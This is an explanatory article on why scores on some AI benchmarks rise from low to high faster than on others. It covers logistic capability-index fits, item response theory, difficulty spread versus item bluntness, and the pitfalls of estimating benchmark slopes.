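# Why some AI benchmarks rise from low to high scores faster than others

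## What does it mean for one benchmark to rise faster than another?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers test many AI models on the same benchmark and compare their scores, usually the percentage of items (single questions or tasks) that each model gets right. For example, GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of bugs in real software that the model has to fix. Most of these models are large language models, which developers train on very large bodies of text. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute varies so widely between models that people count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

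As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Scores stay near the bottom while almost every item is too hard, then climb, then flatten out once few items remain unsolved. On the OTIS Mock AIME, for example, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1%, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. The best score among models released by July 2024 was still only 10%, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91%.

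A useful definition of "faster" has to describe a benchmark's whole rise from low to high scores. The number of points gained per month is a poor way to compare benchmarks because it depends on which part of that rise the models have reached.

### Midpoint, slope and width

To draw the curve one first needs a horizontal axis that stands for how good a model is. A capability index provides one: it is a single number per model, estimated from the model's scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such an index from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that every score follows one formula:

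score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, while D and α describe the benchmark. D is the midpoint of the curve. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the score is one half. The score approaches 0 when C is far below D and 1 when C is far above it. The slope, α, determines how abruptly the score rises from near 0 to near 1. The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where the score rises at a rate of α/4 per unit of capability.

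The slope is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a distance. A score of 0.9 requires exp(−α(C − D)) to equal 1/9, which happens when C lies ln 9/α above the midpoint. The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 0.1 falls the same distance below. The width of the benchmark, meaning the stretch of the axis over which it goes from 10% to 90%, is therefore

width = 2 ln 9 / α ≈ 4.39 / α

Doubling the slope halves the width. Here, one benchmark rises faster than another if its width is smaller. The logistic formula is partly a convenience, because Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well.

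Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the index called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Both have a midpoint of 145.4 ECI points, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model at 140 points should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 points should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. By the formula above, the widths are about 55 points for WeirdML and 21 for ARC-AGI, so a model has to improve more than twice as much to go from low to high scores on WeirdML, even though the two benchmarks are equally hard overall.

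These slopes can be interpreted only on their own scale. The ECI's units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 2025 paper instead set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one of the paper's units corresponds to roughly 24 ECI points, and a slope of 4 in the paper to about 0.17 on the ECI. This conversion is rough because the two fits use different data and statistical methods.

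The midpoint and the slope are easy to confuse. GPT-5 scored 91% on the OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder mathematics problems. That gap shows that FrontierMath has the higher midpoint, but not which benchmark's curve is steeper.

The same confusion affects talk of benchmark "saturation". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models score near the apparent ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated. But a benchmark's age at saturation depends on both its slope and its midpoint. A benchmark with quite a shallow slope can saturate soon after its release if its midpoint was low, while a steep one can spend years near zero before it rises.

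### Floor and ceiling

Few real benchmarks run from exactly 0% to exactly 100%. A model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions scores about 25%, and this guessing score is the benchmark's floor. At the other end, some items have wrong answer keys or unclear wording, so even a perfect model would lose marks. The highest score that such errors allow is the ceiling. With both included, the formula becomes

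score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

D is now the point at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and the width runs from 10% to 90% of the distance between them. For example, on a benchmark with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, the midpoint falls at a raw score of 60% and the width covers the climb from 32% to 88%. Another option is to rescale the scores before fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for one of its indices, subtracting the guessing score from each raw score and dividing the result by the distance from guessing score to ceiling.

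### Three ways to state the same steepness

A capability index is the natural axis for comparing benchmarks, but few people have an intuition for its units. People more often ask how many years a benchmark will last, or how much more training compute models will need to master it. These questions replace the capability axis with time or training compute.

A plot of benchmark scores against compute should use a logarithmic axis for compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument for this. Suppose that a correct answer requires a model to produce T tokens (word fragments) in a row, each right with probability exp(−L), where L is the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is exp(−LT). Loss is known to fall as a power of training compute, so each halving of the loss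 requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Accuracy is therefore an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute.

The independence assumption is an idealisation, and the argument explains the shape of the curve better than how fast it rises. Fogelson and colleagues cite a standard estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% under their formula would take almost nine orders of magnitude more compute, far more than in the worked example below.

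There is also direct evidence for the sigmoid shape. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best scores that models typically attain at each level of compute on six benchmarks. They fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, with a floor and a ceiling. The sigmoid did about as well as a much more flexible curve when tested on models released later than those used for the fit.

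Converting widths between the axes takes two rates. Write g for the number of capability units that the best models gain each year. Write k for the number of units that a model gains when its training compute rises by one natural-log unit, that is, by a factor of about 2.72, with the training recipe unchanged. If both relations are straight lines, the S-curve keeps its shape on every axis and only its width changes:

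width in years = width in capability units / g

width in orders of magnitude of compute = width in capability units / (k ln 10)

The ln 10, about 2.30, is there because a tenfold increase contains that many natural-log units.

A benchmark with a slope of 4 on the 2025 paper's scale has a width of 4.39/4, or 1.10 capability units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.0 years. Their 95% confidence interval for the pace is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which gives a range of 1.6 to 2.4 years for the climb.

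The average estimate of k for compute is 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.30, or 0.39 units, and the same climb takes about 2.8 tenfold increases, or roughly 700 times as much compute.

The compute figure is the less certain one. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. They had three such groups, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The estimates of k were 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. At 0.20, the example benchmark has a width of about 2.4 orders of magnitude, which means needing about 240 times the compute. At 0.12, the width is about 4.0 orders of magnitude, or about 9,500 times the compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low LLaMA 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

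The rates do not affect which of two benchmarks is steeper, as long as the same g and k apply to both. But any figure in years depends on the rates, and the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 ECI points a year for the best reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models before them. At 14 points a year, WeirdML's width is about 3.9 years and ARC-AGI's is about 1.5.

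### Why years and compute answer different questions

In the example, the 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute apply to someone who keeps one recipe and only trains larger versions of the same model. The 2.0 years apply to the best models available at each date, which benefit from better algorithms and data as well as more compute. The example therefore does not mean that developers multiply their training compute by 700 in two years, and they do not.

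Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 capability units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Over two years, better algorithms would add about 0.6 of the 1.10 units in the example. The remaining 0.5 would have to come from more compute, which at the average k means an increase of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. This split is uncertain because their range for the contribution of algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

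Fogelson and colleagues combine both contributions in a single measure, effective compute, which is the raw amount of compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, data and hardware. The example benchmark takes 2.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute on either reading. A developer with a fixed recipe has to get all of it from more raw compute, while a forecaster watching the best models can expect better methods to provide a good part.

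Ignoring the difference distorts the estimates. When Ho and colleagues computed k from all models with known compute, regardless of recipe, they got 0.22, and the example's width fell to 2.2 orders of magnitude. Later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so in a simple comparison, some of the gains from better algorithms look like gains from compute.

The difference between plotting scores against time and plotting them against compute can also vary by benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that on four of their six benchmarks, the best attainable score at a given level of compute barely moved between mid-2024 and early 2025. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, it kept rising. They also estimated the best attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Between 2022 and 2026,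 the start and end of their data, this rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Holding parameters fixed does not quite hold compute fixed, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text. Even so, a curve of scores against model size at any one date would have left out almost all of the rise on MATH Level 5. A benchmark like this can look much faster over time than its compute curve would suggest, and which of two benchmarks rises faster may even depend on the axis.

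Akhtar and colleagues write that it remains unclear why some benchmarks saturate quickly while others keep separating models. The same question arises for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, whose slopes differ even when overall difficulty is held equal. According to the difficulty-spread account, benchmarks differ in steepness mainly because some have a wider range of item difficulty than others. Epoch AI interprets the slope the same way.

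## Why would a spread of question difficulties flatten the curve?

If every item in a benchmark became solvable at the same capability, the score would jump from 0% to 100% as models passed that point. If the items became solvable at different capabilities, the score would instead rise item by item as models improved from the level of the easiest items to that of the hardest. The difficulty-spread account consists of this idea and a correction, which is needed because single items do not switch cleanly from unsolvable to solvable.

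### From one item to a whole benchmark

Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, gives every item its own curve. In a standard version, which Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) explains, the chance of a correct answer is

chance of solving the item = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(C − z)))

This is the previous section's formula for a benchmark score applied to a single item, with the item's difficulty, z, replacing the midpoint and its sharpness, d, replacing the slope. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) extended these definitions from exam candidates to AI systems playing video games. A high d means that a small gain in capability raises the chance of success a lot, while a low d spreads that rise over a wide range of capability.

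A model's chance of solving a single item rises gradually with its overall capability, for at least two reasons. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail on the next. Two models of equal overall capability also have different gaps in their knowledge, so one may solve an item that the other always misses.

A model's expected benchmark score is the average of all the item curves at that model's capability. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as an average over the benchmark's distribution of difficulties, in which each of the n items has a weight of 1/n at its own difficulty. In this formulation, two benchmarks with equally sharp items can have different curves only if their difficulty distributions differ.

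Items are perfectly sharp if a model always solves those below its capability and never solves those above it, which psychometricians call the Guttman case. The score is then the share of items whose difficulty is below the model's capability. If 30% of the items have difficulties between 1.0 and 1.2, a model that improves from 1.0 to 1.2 gains 30 percentage points. The curve is therefore steep where many items have similar difficulties and flat where few do. The Council of Europe's *Item Response Theory* notes that the usual item curves are continuous and have no such jumps between never and always, so real items smooth out the steps in the score.

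### How the two kinds of width combine

Baker points out that the curve for a whole test has no general formula, so one has to add up the chances of success on every item at each ability level. A formula does exist when everything has the shape of a bell curve.

Let the item difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, which is the difficulty spread. Let a model of capability C solve an item of difficulty z with probability Φ((C − z)/s), where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. The width of the item curve is s, which is small for sharp items and large for blunt ones.

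Such an item curve is equivalent to a random boost or handicap on each attempt. The model's effective capability is C + sε, where ε is a standard normal draw, and the model succeeds if this exceeds z. Now pick an item at random from the benchmark. Its difficulty is μ + τη, where η is another standard normal draw, so the model succeeds if

C − μ > τη − sε

The right-hand side combines two independent normal variables. Its mean is zero and its variance is τ² + s². The chance of success on a random item, which is the expected benchmark score, is therefore

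score = Φ((C − μ) / √(τ² + s²))

Φ reaches 0.1 at −1.28 and 0.9 at +1.28, so the width from 10% to 90% is

width = 2.56 √(τ² + s²)

For items with s = 0.4, a difficulty spread of 0.1 gives a width of 2.56 × √0.17, or 1.06 capability units. Raising the spread to 0.8 increases the width to 2.56 × √0.80, or 2.29 units.

| Difficulty spread τ | Width when s = 0.4 | Score of a model half a unit above the midpoint |
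|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 1.45 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 2.29 | 71% |
| 1.6 | 4.23 | 62% |

Baker gives the usual conversion from these numbers to the logistic slopes of the previous section, in which a logistic sharpness is about 1.7 times the equivalent normal one. Items with s = 0.4 have a logistic sharpness of roughly 4.3, and the benchmarks with spreads of 0.1 and 0.8 have slopes of about 4.1 and 1.9. On the scale of the 2025 index, where the best models gained 0.55 units a year, scores would take 1.9 years to rise from 10% to 90% on the narrow benchmark and 4.2 years on the broad one.

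Bell curves simplify the algebra, but the main result holds without them. For any distribution of difficulties, the benchmark curve is the cumulative distribution of a random item's difficulty plus the noise on that item, and the two variances add. If the items differ in sharpness, the average of their squared widths replaces s². Only the factor 2.56 depends on the shape of the distribution.

### The limit set by item sharpness

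Because the variances add, the larger of the two widths dominates. In the table, cutting the spread from 0.8 to 0.4 shortens the climb by more than a third, while cutting it from 0.2 to zero shortens it by only a tenth. A benchmark whose items are all equally difficult still has a width of 2.56s. Its designers could make the curve steeper only by using sharper items, which have a smaller s.

Baker works through a four-item test that shows how strong this limit can be. The difficulties run from −1 to 0.75, and the sharpnesses from 0.5 to 1.2. The resulting curve is nearly straight between abilities of −2 and +2, with a gentle slope, and Baker attributes the gentle slope to the low to moderate sharpness. This is consistent with the variance rule. The spread of difficulties contributes less than a tenth of the total variance, so making the four items equally difficult would hardly change the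 curve.

A few items even have negative sharpness, meaning that stronger test-takers do worse on them. Baker attributes this to either a badly written item or a misconception common among able students. In an AI benchmark, a wrong answer key can have the same effect, because models that work out the right answer lose the point. As ability increases, such items lower the average score while other items raise it. This flattens the curve and lowers its ceiling, even if the items don't vary in difficulty.

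### Ramps, plateaus and long tails

Scores on two benchmarks can rise in quite different ways even when their question difficulties have the same standard deviation, because the distributions can have different shapes.

If a benchmark's questions are evenly spaced in difficulty, and a model always solves those below its capability level and never those above it, each unit of capability adds the same number of solved questions. The score therefore rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%. If the chance of solving each question instead rises gradually with capability, the line curves at both ends. This may be part of the reason why a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data of Ho and colleagues about as well as a logistic curve, although scattered scores make the two shapes hard to distinguish anyway.

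Two separate clusters of difficulty produce a plateau. If half of the items are at −1 and half at +1, with s = 0.4, a model that improves from −0.5 to +0.5 gains only 11 points, because it has already mastered most of the easy half and is not yet strong enough for the hard half. The same improvement adds 36 points on a benchmark whose difficulties have the same spread but are normally distributed. The widths of the two curves are almost identical, at 2.67 and 2.76 units, so width alone doesn't show that the first curve rises in two fast steps with a plateau between them.

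Real scores show the same pattern if one pools an easy and a hard benchmark. Epoch AI's data include five models with scores on both GSM8K and the OTIS Mock AIME. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, for instance, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the AIME problems. If the two sets counted equally, the weakest of the five, Llama 3.1-8B, would score about 43% and the strongest, GPT-4o mini, about 49%, a gain of some 6 points over more than 10 ECI points. The pooled score rises faster once models start to solve more of the AIME problems. GPT-4.5, another 10 ECI points higher, solved 38% of them, which would put its pooled score at about 65% if it does as well as GPT-4 on GSM8K.

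Sun and colleagues study a more local version of this problem, which they call a coverage gap. They prove that if a model improves only on items in an interval of difficulty where the benchmark has none, then in the worst case no number of repeated runs will reveal the improvement. In their estimates for 25 benchmarks, the five largest gaps in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, which have 30 problems each, together cover about half of the range from the easiest problem to the hardest.

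However, gaps of this size don't necessarily produce visible plateaus. The theorem allows a model to improve at only one level of difficulty. In the difficulty-spread account, a rise in capability improves the model's chances on all items, especially those near its level. If the chance of solving an item rises gradually with capability, items on either side of a gap keep raising the score as the model crosses it. With two equal clusters and normal item curves, the curve starts to flatten in the middle only when the clusters are more than 2s apart.

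A third common shape has a long tail of hard items. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), most capable models quickly solve a large proportion of a typical benchmark's items, while a small proportion stays unsolved for much longer and accounts for most of the score differences among the best systems. Under this account, the curve should be lopsided, so a symmetrical sigmoid would fit it poorly. Suppose that 85% of the items have difficulty 0 and the other 15% have difficulty 2, again with s = 0.4. The score goes from 10% to 80% in 1.10 capability units and from 80% to 90% in another 1.20. The full width is 2.30, about the same as for the broad benchmark in the table, even though most of these items are equally hard.

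### Wide spread or blunt items?

The score depends on τ and s only through the sum τ² + s². A benchmark with τ = 0.8 and s = 0.4 has the same curve as one with τ = 0.4 and s = 0.8, or one with no spread (τ = 0) and s ≈ 0.89. Nobody can distinguish these benchmarks by their overall scores, however many models they test.

A benchmark's fitted slope reflects both the spread of its items' difficulties and how blunt the items are. Ho and colleagues, like Epoch AI, interpret the slope as a measure of difficulty spread, but we can use slopes to rank benchmarks by spread only if their items are about equally sharp.

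Item-level results can distinguish a spread of question difficulties from bluntness in the individual items. A model exactly at the midpoint scores 50% on any of these benchmarks. With τ = 0.8 and s = 0.4, it solves an item one standard deviation easier than average 98% of the time and an item one standard deviation harder 2% of the time. With no spread and s = 0.89, it has a 50% chance of solving each item. If the bluntness s comes entirely from randomness between attempts, two runs of the model will agree on about 80% of the items in the first case and 50% in the second.

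Repeated runs of a single model are not enough to measure how sharp the cutoff is between questions that models of a given capability can and can't solve, because they miss differences between models. If a model always gave the same answer to each question, its cutoff would look perfectly sharp, even if equally capable models solved different questions. It is therefore also necessary to test several models at each level of capability.

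Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured each item's difficulty and bluntness separately. They ordered six models from weakest to strongest and collected 20 answers from each model to every item. For each item, they fitted a non-decreasing curve to the six success rates. The point along the ordering of models where half of the item's total gain had occurred corresponds to its difficulty, and the distance between the 25% and 75% points corresponds to its bluntness.

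Hu and colleagues did this for six benchmarks and three different sets of models. Among items on which success rose at all, those in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, had the widest transitions on average with all three sets. Depending on the set, 48% to 58% of GPQA items also showed suspiciously large reversals, in which a stronger model did worse than a weaker one, compared with 4% to 8% of the competition problems in MATH. So if GPQA's curve is gradual, blunt items are plausibly part of the reason. The transition widths are only a rough guide to s, because they are measured in steps between six ranked models, and one step can be a larger jump in capability than another.

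There is some support for the simple formula's use of a single s within one benchmark. Sun and colleagues compared a model in which all items of a benchmark are equally sharp with one in which each item has its own sharpness. Equal sharpness did better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks under a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. However, most of the fits used only 12 language models, and with so few the criterion will tend to reject a separate parameter for every item. The result also cannot show whether different benchmarks have equally sharp items, because the fit fixes the sharpness at one in every benchmark and any real difference is absorbed into the units.

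### Breadth of topic is something else

Subject matter affects how fast a benchmark's scores rise only through the difficulties of its items, because the formula has no term for topic. Covering many subjects therefore does not by itself make a benchmark slow, though people often explain slow benchmarks that way.

The variance in question difficulty, τ², is the sum of the variance within topics and the variance between the topics' average difficulties. Having many topics therefore flattens the curve only if models master them at different levels of capability. With s = 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 within each topic, the curve is 1.06 units wide whether the benchmark has one topic or a hundred that are equally hard on average. If the hundred topics' average difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.8, the width grows to 2.31 units.

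The opposite case is a benchmark that covers one topic over a huge range of difficulty, such as a hypothetical mathematics test made of equal parts GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Its questions would run from school arithmetic to problems that challenge professional mathematicians. GPT-4 would have scored about 31%, assuming it solved almost nothing on FrontierMath, where the somewhat stronger GPT-4o scored 0%. GPT-5 would have scored about 70%, assuming it did no worse than GPT-4 on the arithmetic. Between the same two models, the score on the AIME part alone rose from 1% to 91%. The AIME score rises faster because its questions span a narrower range of difficulty, even though all three parts are mathematics.

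Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo consider a pocket calculator a general multiplier even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, but not a calculator that can multiply only even numbers. They argue that a system can be good at nearly all problems up to a certain difficulty, even in a very broad class. If AI models were like this, scores on a benchmark that covered a broad class of problems at one level of difficulty could still rise steeply.

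Models are specialised to some extent, which a single capability number does not capture. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The formula can include specialisation by letting each model's capability vary from topic to topic, with standard deviation ω. On a benchmark of many topics, a model's strengths and weaknesses average out, and the width becomes 2.56√(τ² + s² + ω²). On a one-topic benchmark, a model's strength or weakness in that topic shifts its whole score up or down, so individual scores scatter around the curve and are harder to predict. Averaged over many models, the one-topic curve has the same width as the broad one, so it is no steeper.

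The size of ω probably depends on which models one compares. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, estimated the abilities of small language models separately on ten benchmarks and found that most pairs of estimates were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.99 between the easier and harder halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. But these models differed mainly in size and training time, so one would expect them to improve on everything together. Rival companies' models, trained on different data for different customers, could differ more in which topics they do best on. Even when the same models do best on two topics, so that the correlation is high, one topic can be nearly solved while scores on the other have hardly begun to rise.

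### The same account in training compute

Truong and colleagues also give a version of the account that uses training compute instead of capability. They used 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training. The models had from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on 25 mixtures of data. The ten benchmarks contained 37,682 multiple-choice questions in total.

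For a given data mixture, estimated ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. With compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, this gives

ability = a · log(FLOP) + b

They put this ability into each question's own sigmoid and averaged over the N questions:

score = (1/N) Σ σ(d_j (a · log(FLOP) + b − z_j))

Here σ is the logistic function, d_j and z_j are the sharpness and difficulty of question j, and a and b are numbers specific to the training recipe. Each question has its own S-curve in the logarithm of compute, and the benchmark's curve is the average of these. If the difficulties and the questions' curves are roughly normal, the benchmark's curve has a width of 2.56√(τ² + s²) / (a ln 10) orders of magnitude of compute, where the ability formula uses natural logarithms. The coefficient a plays the same role as k in the previous section.

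In the version of Truong and colleagues, the steepness of the curve follows from the properties of the questions. The more common way of predicting benchmark scores from compute is to fit a curve that relates compute to the model's prediction error on the benchmark, and then a sigmoid that relates this error to the score. Researchers fit both separately for each benchmark, so the steepness is a fitted number with no further explanation.

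Researchers tested this by splitting each benchmark into an easy and a hard half. They estimated the models' abilities from the easy half alone, then used those abilities and the known properties of the hard questions to predict the curve for the hard half. The predictions were close to the actual curves on most benchmarks, and abilities estimated from the easier ARC set also predicted the curve for the harder one. This supports the idea that a common ability moves the curves for individual questions together. It is weaker evidence about what determines how steep the benchmark's curve is, because the properties of the hard questions were estimated from other models' answers to those same questions.

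The method failed to capture a trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and on two other benchmarks. Truong and colleagues attribute the failure on BoolQ to its questions being nearly all alike in difficulty and sharpness. Similar difficulty alone should have had the opposite effect, because a set of sharp questions at one difficulty measures ability very precisely near that difficulty, and its score should rise steeply there. BoolQ's questions instead gave little information at any level of ability, which suggests that they were not sharp. Their low sharpness seems to have kept the curve from being steep despite the narrow spread of difficulties.

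### Predictions that could fail

It is easy to fit this account to any single benchmark after the fact, because whenever scores rise slowly, one can suppose that the question difficulties vary widely. Testing the account requires measuring the difficulties independently of the curve they are supposed to explain.

If a spread of difficulties flattens the curve, scores on groups of similarly difficult items should rise faster than scores on the whole benchmark. For example, the benchmark with τ = 0.8 and s = 0.4 has a width of 2.29. If its items are sorted by difficulty into five equal groups, the middle group should have a width of only about 1.07. The easiest and hardest groups should have widths of about 1.4 because they contain the most extreme items. If instead τ = 0.4 and s = 0.8, the overall curve is identical, but the groups should have widths of about 2.1, only slightly less than the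 whole benchmark. We can therefore also use the groups' widths to tell how much of a benchmark's width comes from the spread of difficulties and how much comes from blunt items.

Testing this by sorting a benchmark's questions into groups of similar difficulty requires two precautions. Different models should be used to sort the questions and to draw the curves, because otherwise lucky and unlucky answers would create false differences in difficulty. The test should also include random groups of the same size, whose curves should on average be no steeper than the full benchmark's. If the carefully sorted groups had curves no steeper than the random ones, the spread of difficulties could not be what makes scores on that benchmark rise slowly.

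The account also predicts a pattern across benchmarks: measured spread should predict width once item sharpness is held fixed. Squaring the formula for the width gives

width² = 6.57 τ² + 6.57 s²

Among benchmarks with equally sharp items, a plot of squared width against squared difficulty spread (τ²) should be close to a straight line. Its slope should be about 6.57, and its intercept should be the squared width of a benchmark whose items are all equally difficult.

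This test needs difficulties on a scale that all the benchmarks share. Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, which removes the differences in spread being tested, so their estimates can't be used without changes. The test also needs a separate measure of item sharpness, because a benchmark with a narrow spread and blunt items can rise as slowly as one with a wide spread and sharp items. If spread still didn't predict width after adjusting for sharpness, something else would have to explain why benchmarks differ in steepness.

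## How is steepness estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Researchers have to estimate a benchmark's slope rather than read it directly from the scores, because the capability axis is also an estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated slopes and capabilities together, using scores that cover only about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

### Fitting capabilities and slopes together

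The logistic formula can be rearranged to show where the slopes come from:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Subtracting one model's log-odds from another's on the same benchmark cancels D and leaves α times the gap between their capabilities. In the earlier comparison, models at 140 and 150 ECI points had predicted scores of 39% and 59% on WeirdML, a log-odds gap of 0.8, and 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI, a gap of 2.0. Because the capability gap is the same on both benchmarks, ARC-AGI must be about 2.5 times as steep as WeirdML, whatever the size of that gap.

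Real scores are never this consistent, so Ho and colleagues used least squares, which means finding the values that make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a standard algorithm adjusted the numbers from there. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks to each other.

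The scores alone do not determine the scale on which slope, capability and difficulty are measured. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's slope and difficulty in advance, so a slope of 4 on their scale means four times as steep as WinoGrande. They then had 253 numbers left to estimate, with about five scores for each.

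They also applied L2 regularisation with a strength of 0.1, a penalty that grows with the square of the fitted numbers and keeps poorly determined ones from becoming extreme. It also pulls slopes towards zero, which makes scores appear to rise more slowly than they do. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reran the ECI fit with and without the penalty. The average slope of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards was about 1.5 times that of older ones with the penalty, and about twice without it. Lewis considers the penalty mild, but a change of that size matters when comparing the steepness of benchmarks.

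Ho and colleagues interpret a benchmark's slope as the spread in difficulty among its questions, but they did not measure that spread. Results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, so they used only average scores, such as a model's accuracy over all of the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Their interpretation therefore assumes that the spread in difficulty explains the slope, and the slopes cannot be used as evidence that it does. The paper gives error bars for capabilities and difficulties but not for slopes.

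### Benchmarks with scores at only one end

A slope is easy to estimate if some models score low on the benchmark, some in the middle and some high. Many benchmarks lack such a range. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, most of the scores that Ho and colleagues had were low.

Suppose a model of capability 2.5 scores 3% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's midpoint is then 3.37 if the slope is 4, or 4.24 if the slope is 2. For a weaker model of capability 2.0, the predicted scores are 0.4% with the steeper curve and 1.1% with the shallower one. On a benchmark of 100 items, they differ by less than one correct answer, which chance can easily hide. Yet the shallower curve is twice as wide, and if the best models improve by 0.55 capability units a year, they would reach its midpoint about 1.6 years later.

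Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If so, they probably underestimated the slopes too, because a curve with a more distant midpoint must be shallower to produce the same low scores. Lewis likewise suggests that very easy and very hard benchmarks may have low fitted slopes simply because most models score near the floor or ceiling, or because there are too few scores to fit a curve.

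One safeguard is to set a minimum standard for the data. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which fits a similar index to study AI prices, accepts a benchmark as an anchor only if it has at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024. The later models' scores must also have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, which rules out benchmarks where they all score about the same.

A related error can make multiple-choice tests look less steep than they are. Ho and colleagues fitted curves that run from 0% to 100%, with no floor for guessing. Suppose a four-option test has a true slope of 4 and a midpoint of 2, above a floor of 25%. Models at 1.5 and 2.5 then score 34% and 91%. A curve from 0% to 100% through these two scores has a slope of only 3.0, which gives a width of 1.47 units instead of the true 1.10. The error is larger when the curve is fitted to weaker models. Between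 capabilities of 1.0 and 1.5, the score rises only from 26% to 34%, which gives an apparent slope of 0.7. The current ECI has extra parameters for each benchmark's floor and ceiling.

### Specialised skills

Some benchmarks look shallow because their scores are plotted against a general capability index, which is a poor measure of the specialised skill they test. Scores may rise steeply with that skill, but models of equal general capability differ in it, so scores rise more gradually with the index.

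The formula from the previous section indicates the size of this effect. If a benchmark's difficulty spread and item bluntness together give √(τ² + s²) = 0.4, its width is 1.02 units when measured against the relevant skill. If models' levels of that skill differ from their general capability with a standard deviation of 0.3, the width against the general index is 1.28 units. The benchmark appears about a quarter wider, even though its questions are the same.

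Ho and colleagues found gaps between predicted and actual scores for Claude and Gemini models on SWE-Bench Verified and GeoBench. These gaps are scatter of this kind, so the fitted slopes of the two benchmarks probably understate how fast scores rise with skill at coding or interpreting images.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for such patterns across the whole dataset. Burnham used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave positive, fairly similar weights to all the main benchmarks, so it resembles a general capability. The second gave positive weights to benchmarks of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard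 mathematics. The models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 ranked lowest.

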